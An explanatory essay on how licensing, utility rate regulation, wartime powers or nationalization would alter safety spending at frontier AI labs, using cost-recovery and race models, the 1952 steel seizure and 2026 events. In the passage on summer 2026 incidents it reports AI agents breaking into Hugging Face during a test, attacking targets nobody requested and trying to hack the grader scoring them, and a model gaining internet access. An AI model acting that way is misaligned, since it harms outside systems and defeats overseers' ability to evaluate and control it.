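# How Utility Regulation or Wartime Nationalization Would Change Safety Incentives at Frontier AI Labs

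## What would utility regulation or wartime control of an AI lab involve?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models among the most capable yet built. Its managers answer to private owners and decide what to build, how carefully to test it and when to sell it. In other industries, governments have taken over such decisions by regulating private firms, commanding them in wartime, or owning them. By 2026, American officials, scholars and members of Congress were discussing versions of all three for AI.

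The effect of any of these on safety depends on how it changes a lab's safety investment, which is the money, computing and staff time the lab uses, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance or size of harm from its models. Part of this investment goes to testing, before release, whether a model can help someone break into a network or engineer a pathogen. Part goes to security, both to stop thieves from copying a model and to keep a model under test from reaching outside systems. Another part goes to alignment research, which looks for ways to make models do what their developers intend, a problem that is still unsolved. A lab also loses sales when it delays a release. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the general public because of its skill at cyberattacks, and gave it only to selected technology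 companies and organizations responsible for critical software.

Much of this spending and some of the accidents occur before any customer uses the product. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the incidents of summer 2026 arose in research and testing. Badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved had not gone on sale, so a regulator whose authority began at the point of sale would have had no authority over these incidents.

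### Six forms of control

Governments have used six main forms of control, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Who decides | Who pays | Who keeps the profit | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A regulator decides who may operate and on what conditions; managers decide the rest | The firm | The owners | National banks, which need a federal charter |
| Utility regulation | Managers run the firm; a commission controls entry, prices or returns, and duties of service | Customers, through approved rates | The owners, within limits the commission sets | Electric power companies from the early 1900s |
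| Compulsion order | The government, on one product or act | The buyer pays for goods; the firm usually bears the cost of compliance | The owners | The 2023 order that AI developers report safety tests |
| Government operation | Officials, often through the existing managers | The firm's own revenue, with the treasury exposed to claims for compensation | The owners, unless officials direct otherwise | American steel mills, 1952 |
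| Part ownership | Managers, with the government as one shareholder | The treasury, which buys the shares | Private owners and the treasury, in proportion | Intel, 2025 |
| Full ownership | Ministers or a public board | The treasury, which compensates the old owners and covers losses | The treasury | British coal mines, 1947 |

Licensing determines which companies may operate but leaves most of their daily business alone. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed a licensing system for AI modeled on the oversight of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, while a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. Both would need new approval every ten years. High-risk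 systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Charter fees would fund the new authority. The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company", an important gap because the same corporation may sell cloud computing, chips and models.

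The federal government has moved faster on part ownership. In August 2025 it bought 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, a 9.9 percent stake, for $8.9 billion and became the largest single shareholder. Much of that money came from grants that Washington had already promised Intel but not yet paid, as Klaassen (2026) explains in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*. By November 2026 the government held stakes in 40 companies, and President Trump had shown interest in stakes in the leading AI labs. Klaassen regards the purchases as bids for control, unlike earlier bailouts, which were rescues.

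A minority stake can carry less control than its place in the table suggests. A holder of 9.9 percent cannot outvote all the other shareholders, whereas the officials who took over the steel mills in 1952 could overrule management without owning any shares. Full ownership would make it clear who is in control, but according to The Cairo Review, a direct takeover of an AI lab would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly.

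### Natural monopoly and the tools of utility law

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a future in which intelligence is a utility "like electricity or water." *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), by Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, sets out what that comparison would mean in law. Sitaraman shows that the category is older and wider than pipes and wires. American governments have applied utility principles to railroads, telegraphs, banks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and horseshoeing blacksmiths. They identified utilities by family resemblance rather than a mechanical test, and three features recur. Utilities tend to supply something that other activities depend on. They tend to sell services, which customers cannot trade among themselves, and this gives the provider power over them. They also tend to be in businesses where something weakens competition.

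That last feature can take several forms. A network may become more valuable with every user who joins, which makes it hard for newcomers to compete. Customers may face high switching costs, which give a firm an effective monopoly over them even where rivals exist. Firms may need to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders. The textbook case is natural monopoly, where one firm can meet the whole demand more cheaply than two or more could. If serving a market requires a fixed outlay F and each unit costs c to produce, one firm producing q units spends F + cq in total, and its average cost, F/q + c, falls as q grows. Two firms that split the same market spend 2F + cq, and the second F buys a duplicate railroad track or set of power lines. Competition then tends either to waste money or to leave a single firm free to overcharge. Sitaraman's somewhat looser definition includes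 natural oligopoly, where a few firms can efficiently serve everyone.

Legislators regulate such markets with several tools. An entry license limits how many firms may build, which prevents what Sitaraman calls destructive competition. In exchange, the firm accepts a duty to serve all comers, with few exceptions. A nondiscrimination rule requires it to treat similar customers alike, which railroads did not do before they were regulated. They secretly gave preferential rates to big shippers such as Standard Oil, as Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recounts. Regulators later made firms file their prices in public documents called tariffs and forbade them to charge anything else.

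Separating business lines goes further than requiring nondiscrimination. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying the commodities of companies in which they held a stake. Without a stake in a coal company, a railroad has no reason to favor that company's coal. They prefer separation where both are available, because an inspector can tell far more easily whether a firm is in a forbidden business than whether it is treating a competitor fairly.

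Rate setting is the tool that bears most directly on spending. American Affairs describes it as "one big division problem": the regulator adds up the firm's costs and divides them by the volume of service. In symbols,

p = (O + rB) / Q,

where O stands for yearly operating costs, including taxes and the wearing-out of equipment, B for the rate base (the capital on which the firm may earn a return), r for the permitted rate of return and Q for the quantity sold. Take an invented lab with $10 billion in yearly operating costs, a rate base of $40 billion and a permitted return of 10 percent. It may collect $14 billion. If it processes 2,000 trillion tokens a year (a token is a fragment of text, the unit in which labs usually bill), the price comes to $7 per million tokens. Now let the lab spend another $1 billion on testing. If the regulator allows cost recovery, permission to charge the expense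 to customers, the price rises to $7.50 and the owners lose nothing. If the regulator refuses, the owners' return falls from $4 billion to $3 billion. Under utility regulation, then, the reward for safety spending would turn partly on a regulator's ruling about which costs count.

Companies have sometimes welcomed this bargain. In 1910 the power magnate Samuel Insull wrote that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted." According to Phenomenal World (2026), he accepted state regulation to keep cities from taking over the business.

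Preventing disasters is not the main purpose of any of these tools, though. Sitaraman groups the aims of utility law under industrial policy (building at scale, reliable service), fair commercial practice (no overcharging or favoritism) and social goals such as universal access. These aims cover poor service quality but not harm to people who never bought the service. Regulators of railroads and power companies did acquire safety duties, but a legislature that copied only the classic economic tools would regulate a lab's dealings with its customers. That would leave out the owners of the websites attacked in the summer of 2026, who were not customers in any relevant sense.

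### Do frontier labs fit?

AI labs closely resemble utilities in some respects. Thousands of other businesses build products on the labs' models, usually through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Training a model also requires enormous spending before the first sale, while answering one more question costs little by comparison. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the first firm in a market collects data from its users and improves its model with that data, which draws more users. They conclude that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models (general models on which others build applications) are likely to survive for each kind of use.

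Their market evidence dates from about 2023, and much of what has happened since counts against the strict version of the claim. Several labs still compete at the frontier. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by a matter of months. The price of a given level of performance has been falling fast. All of these would be unlikely together in a market that had tipped to a single seller.

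The reason may be that the fixed outlay loses its value quickly. A railroad's track lasts for decades, and a rival must match it before carrying any freight. A frontier model falls behind the leaders within months, so the incumbent has to pay F again for the next one, and challengers get another chance to catch up. But if each generation costs much more than the last, fewer firms will be able to pay, and the market could come to resemble the one Narechania and Sitaraman describe.

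They also doubt that open models can keep the market competitive. Models vary in how open they are, and some licenses forbid uses that would threaten the model's owner. Large firms can use free software to extend their own dominance, as Google did with Android. Above all, anyone who runs an open model at scale still needs chips and cloud computing, and those markets are far more concentrated. The article puts Nvidia's share of AI chips at 80 to 95 percent, and three companies dominate the cloud. This last point seems right, but it supports treating the cloud as a utility much more than treating the labs that rent it as utilities.

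A better case for regulating the labs themselves is that customers depend on them. The coding company Windsurf lost its access to Anthropic's Claude after reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf. A proposal described in Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* would forbid model providers with public APIs from discriminating unreasonably among similar users in access, speed, cost or quality. Such a rule makes sense even with four or five competing labs, as long as switching between them is hard for customers.

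So labs look like a natural oligopoly at most, and some regulatory tools would suit them better than others. Nondiscrimination and separation rules could work much as they did for railroads. Rate setting fits worst, because a commission might well take a year to work out a fair price for a model, and by then customers could have moved to a better and cheaper one. An entry license would be easy enough to administer, but it would give its holders a protected position that no lab has so far gained through competition, whereas the economic case for utility regulation normally starts from a monopoly that already exists.

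### Wartime powers and the steel seizure

Wartime control requires only an emergency and a legal power, not a theory of the market like the one behind utility regulation. In the United States, the main statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, passed during the Korean War, which lets the president direct private production for national defense. For example, the president can require a firm to fill government orders before others. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) traces the law's growth from a tool of mobilization into a general instrument of economic policy, which presidents of both parties have used under an increasingly broad idea of national defense.

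President Biden first applied the Act to AI in 2023, with an executive order requiring developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's restrictions on military uses of its models. The Act was written to get goods such as tanks and steel out of factories. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) uses the term "regulatory debt" for the habit of governing new technology through laws written for other industries, by analogy with the hasty patches that make software harder to maintain.

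Compulsion orders stop short of taking over the company. The leading case on a takeover began on April 8, 1952, hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to start, when President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger American troops in Korea. Daily management hardly changed. The secretary told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Unless he directed otherwise, they would keep handling money in their companies' names, and shareholders could still receive dividends. But the government now had final authority over the companies' decisions, above all on the terms of employment, the issue in the strike.

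The companies obeyed under protest, sued, and won. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court reasoned that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. Two statutes, including the DPA, did allow the government to take property under certain conditions, but the administration admitted that it had not met them. It had considered the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow seizures in labor disputes. In Black's view, command of the armed forces did not give the president power to take private property at home to keep production going.

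The ruling restricts presidents who act alone, but it does not protect companies from Congress. Black wrote that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarizes the opinion lawyers today rely on most, a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson. In Jackson's view, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

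The form of control over a frontier lab therefore matters legally as well as economically. The government can cite the DPA when it demands test results, though a court might still question how far the statute extends. A president who sent officials to run a lab, citing only an emergency, would face the objection that defeated Truman, and Congress has since let the DPA's own seizure provisions lapse. Two features of the steel case would matter more in AI. The mills ran under federal control for eight weeks until the courts ruled, which is a long time in an industry where a lead lasts a few months. The Court also observed that the damage from government operation of a going business would be hard to measure, and this would be harder for a lab than for a steel mill because much of a lab's value lies in researchers who are free to resign.

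### Soft nationalization

In 2024 two AI governance researchers, Cheng and Katzke, forecast that the United States would gain substantial control of its AI labs without seizing them, a process they called "soft nationalization." They doubted others' predictions of a new Manhattan Project that would merge the leading labs into one government program, because the companies were too large, too entangled with the rest of the economy and too well protected by law and politics. They also thought government ownership was unnecessary, since officials cared mainly about uses that affected national security and could control those by lesser means. They listed thirteen groups of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. Limits on development, for example, ranged from reporting requirements, through approval of large training runs and licensing, to an outright ban. They still considered full nationalization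 possible as a last resort.

An early critic objected that this treated AI as a normal technology, and argued that a government truly alarmed about superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. Who is right depends on how frightened officials become, and the extreme case has not arisen since 2024.

The forecast has held up well for the more ordinary case. In June 2026, The Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization was "already underway" and that formal nationalization was not close. An executive order that month rejected licensing but invited labs to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The government also ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, after officials came to believe that users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited. The Cairo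 Review expects officials to gain a say over particular releases and then draw the labs into classified work, with priority access to chips and power. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis struck.

The forecast was less accurate about how the government would intervene. Cheng and Katzke imagined it choosing sensible combinations of levers for each situation, but in the Fable 5 affair, White House officials, intelligence agencies and companies appear to have improvised. By public accounts, the warning came from Amazon's cloud division, which gave a private supplier influence over a lab's release that no statute had assigned to it. The voluntary arrangements have also become less voluntary in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to their models, whether or not any law requires it.

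## Would ending competition make labs spend more on safety?

People inside frontier labs often blame competition for the risks their companies take. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If they are right, a regulated monopoly or a single national lab could be more cautious than competing companies. But competition also lets customers and staff leave a reckless lab for a rival, so ending it would remove one reason for labs to be careful.

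### Why a private lab spends on safety

Business customers don't want software that leaks their files, and a company can sue for damages if a lab's model attacks its network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that labs will come to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Staff have some leverage too, because good researchers are scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations and public warnings from former researchers in the weeks before Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rival labs. Legal duties are lighter. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, but Amodei argued in June 2026 that the risks now called for binding rules, including technical testing of models similar to the testing of airplanes. A large enough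 disaster would also ruin a lab's owners along with everyone else, so they have their own reason to prevent one.

Events in the summer of 2026 showed how well these pressures work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for the pause: early evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack skill in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research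 model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Between those dates it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation.

No law required OpenAI to do any of this, so private incentives clearly have some effect, but they took effect late. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

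OpenAI also suffered little commercially afterward. It had launched Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after it announced the first pause, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, Siddiqui reports. It had put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but at the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. One explanation is that the victims of the break-in were outsiders. Customers had lost nothing, and Astra was as useful to them as before.

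### What holds spending back

Competition discourages labs from spending more on safety. A lab that spends three months on extra testing may lose its customers to a competitor. Investors add to the pressure because they pay for expected growth. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who buys at that price is betting that Anthropic will stay at or near the front of the field.

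Many employees doubt that their labs will choose caution under these conditions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many staff no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, some wanted training to stop, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are. But the labs keep training models that they may never be able to sell, which suggests that they want a lead for reasons beyond selling their next product.

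The political scientist Dave Karpf sees the race for market share and investors' money as the problem, but he distrusts the labs' own remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown that bound every lab equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead.

### A model of the spending decision

A simple model helps to separate these pressures. A lab that wants to maximize its own gain keeps adding to its safety spending, S, until

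−D′(S)·b·L = (1 − f) + k.

D(S) is the chance of disaster, which falls as S rises. L is the total loss a disaster would cause, and b is the share of that loss the lab bears. The left side is the expected loss the lab avoids for itself by spending one more dollar on safety. The right side is what that dollar costs the lab. The lab recovers a fraction f of its spending from customers or the treasury, so it pays 1 − f itself. It also gives up k, the value of the lead it loses to rivals for each dollar it spends on safety.

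Suppose that D(S) = 0.02e^(−S), with S in billions of dollars, and that L is $1,000 billion. With no safety spending the chance of disaster is 2 percent, and each further billion removes about 63 percent of whatever chance remains. The condition then becomes 20b·e^(−S) = 1 − f + k, and solving for S gives

S = ln[20b / (1 − f + k)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Situation | b | f | k | Safety spending ($ billion) | Chance of disaster |
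|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing lab | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.5% |
| No rivals | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.0% |
| No rivals, half of spending recovered | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.5% |
| The same, with a smaller share of loss borne | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Social optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.1% |

These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured b or k for a real lab. In the example, ending competition more than doubles spending but still leaves it at less than a quarter of the optimum, because nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people. Some of that gap is hard to close. A lab valued at $1.4 trillion might be unable to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, because most of its value consists of expected profits, which the disaster would probably wipe out.

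The formula depends only on the ratio of b to 1 − f + k. With no cost recovery, removing the rivals has the same effect as raising the lab's share of the loss from 10 to 15 percent. But if the arrangement that removed the rivals also cut that share below about 6.7 percent, the lab would spend less on safety than it did under competition. A government could easily cause that by protecting its chosen lab from lawsuits. Guaranteed cost recovery would increase safety spending by raising f.

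If Amodei's race to the top worked, k would be negative, since each dollar spent on safety would win customers instead of losing them. At k = −0.2, the lab spends $0.92 billion on safety, and ending competition would reduce that to $0.69 billion. k could be negative for the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as whether a model deletes their files. That is much less plausible for security during training, which customers never see, and the rush to buy Astra suggests that they didn't much mind its failure.

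The model leaves out the harm that delay does to society. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If labs pursue safety by waiting, patients and others are harmed, and the optimal spending is lower than $3 billion. The model also assumes that spending more money improves safety, but the researchers who spoke to Mills had found no technical way to control the most advanced AI models. If that remains true, D hardly falls as spending rises, and the useful way to invest in safety is to take more time.

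### Races and the number of competitors

Race models are meant to explain k, which the spending model takes as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best known one, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

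Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Gain and loss balance when

s = μ/(e·n),

as long as that is below 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the five teams halve their enmity, it falls to 60 percent.

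More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second-place team, but a close race leaves little room for safety. In the same example, the chance of disaster becomes 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Because test scores are published, today's labs are closer to this case than to one in which they don't know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, although they find one exception. Extra teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

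The advice to merge follows partly from two simplifying assumptions in the model. Precautions slow a team down but require no spending, and a disaster wipes out everything the winner hoped to gain. A team with no rivals would therefore take every precaution. In the spending model's terms, safety is free and b is 1. A real monopoly would have to pay for safety and would bear only part of the loss, so a merger would improve safety less than Armstrong and colleagues predict. They also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but several labs had security incidents in 2026 while testing unreleased models.

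Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe teams move more slowly and also pay a cost, while unsafe teams risk a setback that affects only them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public discovers a team's unsafe methods, after which nobody adopts its products and it earns nothing. Discovery with those consequences would be a strong deterrent, but OpenAI disclosed its failures and went on to have more customers than it could serve. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the original model with an advance promise to share exceptional profits. This lowers enmity, because a firm that will receive part of its rival's winnings loses less by coming second.

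*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies. But if labs behave similarly, the ones that are behind would be the hardest to persuade to slow down, and the leader's caution would do little to restrain them.

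### How much of the haste comes from rivalry?

The economist Li Gan comes closest to giving a numerical answer in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI able to automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to devote to making models more capable. Reaching the end of this period early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs. Each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds. The model therefore includes terms similar to both k (the prize) and b (the fraction of the risk that a lab counts).

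In Gan's model, racing labs devote half their computing to capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint value, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. The risk would be 12 percent if speed no longer affected who won the prize but each lab still counted only a third of the risk from its own research. It would be 33 percent if the contest continued but each lab counted all of that risk. Rivalry therefore accounts for 39 to 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, depending on which cause Gan removes first, and 65 percent on average. If the risk from racing is set at 25 percent instead, the average falls to 44 percent.

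These results partly support the employees' complaint. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce labs that put half their computing into racing, which builds a large role for rivalry into the calculation. The common rule also leaves only 0.06 percent of computing for capability research, which is close to a complete halt and would be hard to defend if the model counted the public benefits of better AI. The dependence on starting risk seems more robust. When AI is less dangerous, more of the problem lies in who bears the loss, and a government would gain less by removing competitors.

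Gan also finds that a safety spending rule can lose part of its effect if it doesn't limit speed. When every lab must put 25 percent of its computing into safety instead of 5 percent, racing labs raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent when the same rule is combined with a common limit on research. A utility commission that approved only safety budgets would have this problem.

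Risk also depends on the number of labs. In the baseline, it is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. The same formulas imply that a single lab would choose the pace set by the common rule, because it would have no rival to beat and would take into account all the risk to its own value. It would still ignore losses to everyone else.

### Why the labs can't simply agree to slow down

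In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone does little to reduce the risk. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A voluntary joint promise would not hold either, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

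American labs that want to agree on a pace also face a legal problem. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the essay calling for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would dictate break antitrust law and reduce the value of what subscribers buy. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

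The suit thus challenges a joint slowdown that would protect the labs' lead, while leaving each lab free to slow down alone and lose it. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt the companies. Some cooperation may already be lawful. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that qualifying research ventures and standard-setting fall under a "rule of reason", which means courts weigh their benefits against harm to competition. An agreement on safety standards would probably do better under that test than an agreement on the pace of development.

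President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on September 29 he and the leaders of five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight. Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed, though audits might still reduce risk by improving safety work.

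If labs cannot safely agree among themselves, the surest way to reduce k is for the state to impose a common rule or put a single organization in charge. Merging the labs is a much bigger step than a rule on pace, which would require neither public ownership nor a guaranteed return and would leave several labs in business.

### One national project

The case for a merger is partly about security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running an AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private labs could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a comfortable American lead would leave time to work on safety. Someone who steals a model can catch up without doing the research, so better security could reduce the pressure to hurry.

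In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, written for the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) tentatively conclude that merging Western projects would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power in whoever controlled the merged project. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) A single project would end the race among Western labs and present thieves with fewer targets, and it could pool computing and staff. Its effect on the pace of progress is unclear, since pooled computing would speed work up while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. Hadshar and Davidson would rather see people improve whatever projects exist than push for a merger.

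A merger would also remove some of the pressures that make private labs careful. Researchers who thought the national project was reckless would have no rival lab to join. Outside criticism might also weaken. After the Hugging Face break-in, the head of a competing lab publicly analyzed the failure and committed his own company to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. A single project would have no competitor with a reason to do either.

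*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. The winner may also lose control of what it has built, and a government that keeps control would hold enough power to undermine democracy at home. This objection applies to a national project meant to beat China, but has much less force against one that a government sets up to slow development.

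### Would rivalry with China keep k above zero?

Merging every American lab would still leave Chinese competitors, the best of which trail the American frontier by only months. Customers could switch to Chinese models, many of them free to download, if an American monopoly became slow or expensive. The administration also says the country is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks objected that a new regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not adopt the same constraints, according to Fortune (2026).

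Some of k would therefore remain after a merger, and how much depends on who feels the competitive pressure. If a merger reduced k from 0.5 to 0.2 in the worked example, spending would rise from $0.29 billion to $0.51 billion, a little over half the gain from removing rivals entirely. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams don't know anyone's capability, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 face the same risk as two national projects with an enmity of 1. A merger that replaced competing companies with hostile national projects could therefore lose its safety benefit.

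Whether the two governments could agree to slow down depends partly on whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise of restraint is worthless without enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think the contest over superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, where each side prefers restraint if the other does the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the prisoner's dilemma in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than its advocates believe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

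Even if these critics are right about the payoffs, cooperation in a trust dilemma depends on trust, and each government would need to check what the other was training. Amodei puts global coordination last in his plan and concedes that compliance would be hard to verify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race makes this harder by encouraging secrecy and discouraging joint work on safety. Governments could remove the rivalry by building AI together. Forethought explored this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), though most of the series is unfinished work that the group doesn't plan to continue.

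Until something of that kind exists, politics would set k for a nationalized lab. A private company weighs caution against lost sales, but officials who believe that coming second means military defeat may value the lead far more. With k at 0.8 and everything else as in the worked example, the nationalized lab would spend about $0.1 billion on safety, roughly a third of what the competing private lab spends.

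## Would guaranteed cost recovery make labs spend more on safety?

A lab without rivals would still have to pay for its precautions. Utility regulation can let it pass that expense on to customers, which in the spending model makes safety cheaper for the owners. If customers paid all of it and no competitor threatened the lab, the owners would have no financial reason to hold safety spending down, and the total would depend on what the regulator approved. Economists have studied how power and telephone companies behave under rules like these since the 1960s. Much of their work examines how the rules, as a side effect, lead companies to prefer the kinds of spending that are rewarded.

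### How a regulator sets a utility's revenue

A utility commission works out how much a company may collect in a year by adding four items:

revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × rate base).

Customers reimburse operating expenses, which include pay, electricity and rent, dollar for dollar. They repay the price of equipment gradually over its working life through depreciation, which shrinks the rate base. Suppose a lab has operating expenses of $4 billion, depreciation of $2 billion, taxes of $0.5 billion and a rate base of $20 billion. A permitted return of 10 percent on the rate base adds $2 billion, so the lab may collect 4 + 2 + 0.5 + 2 = $8.5 billion. If the commission approves another $0.5 billion a year for safety researchers, the total rises to $9 billion.

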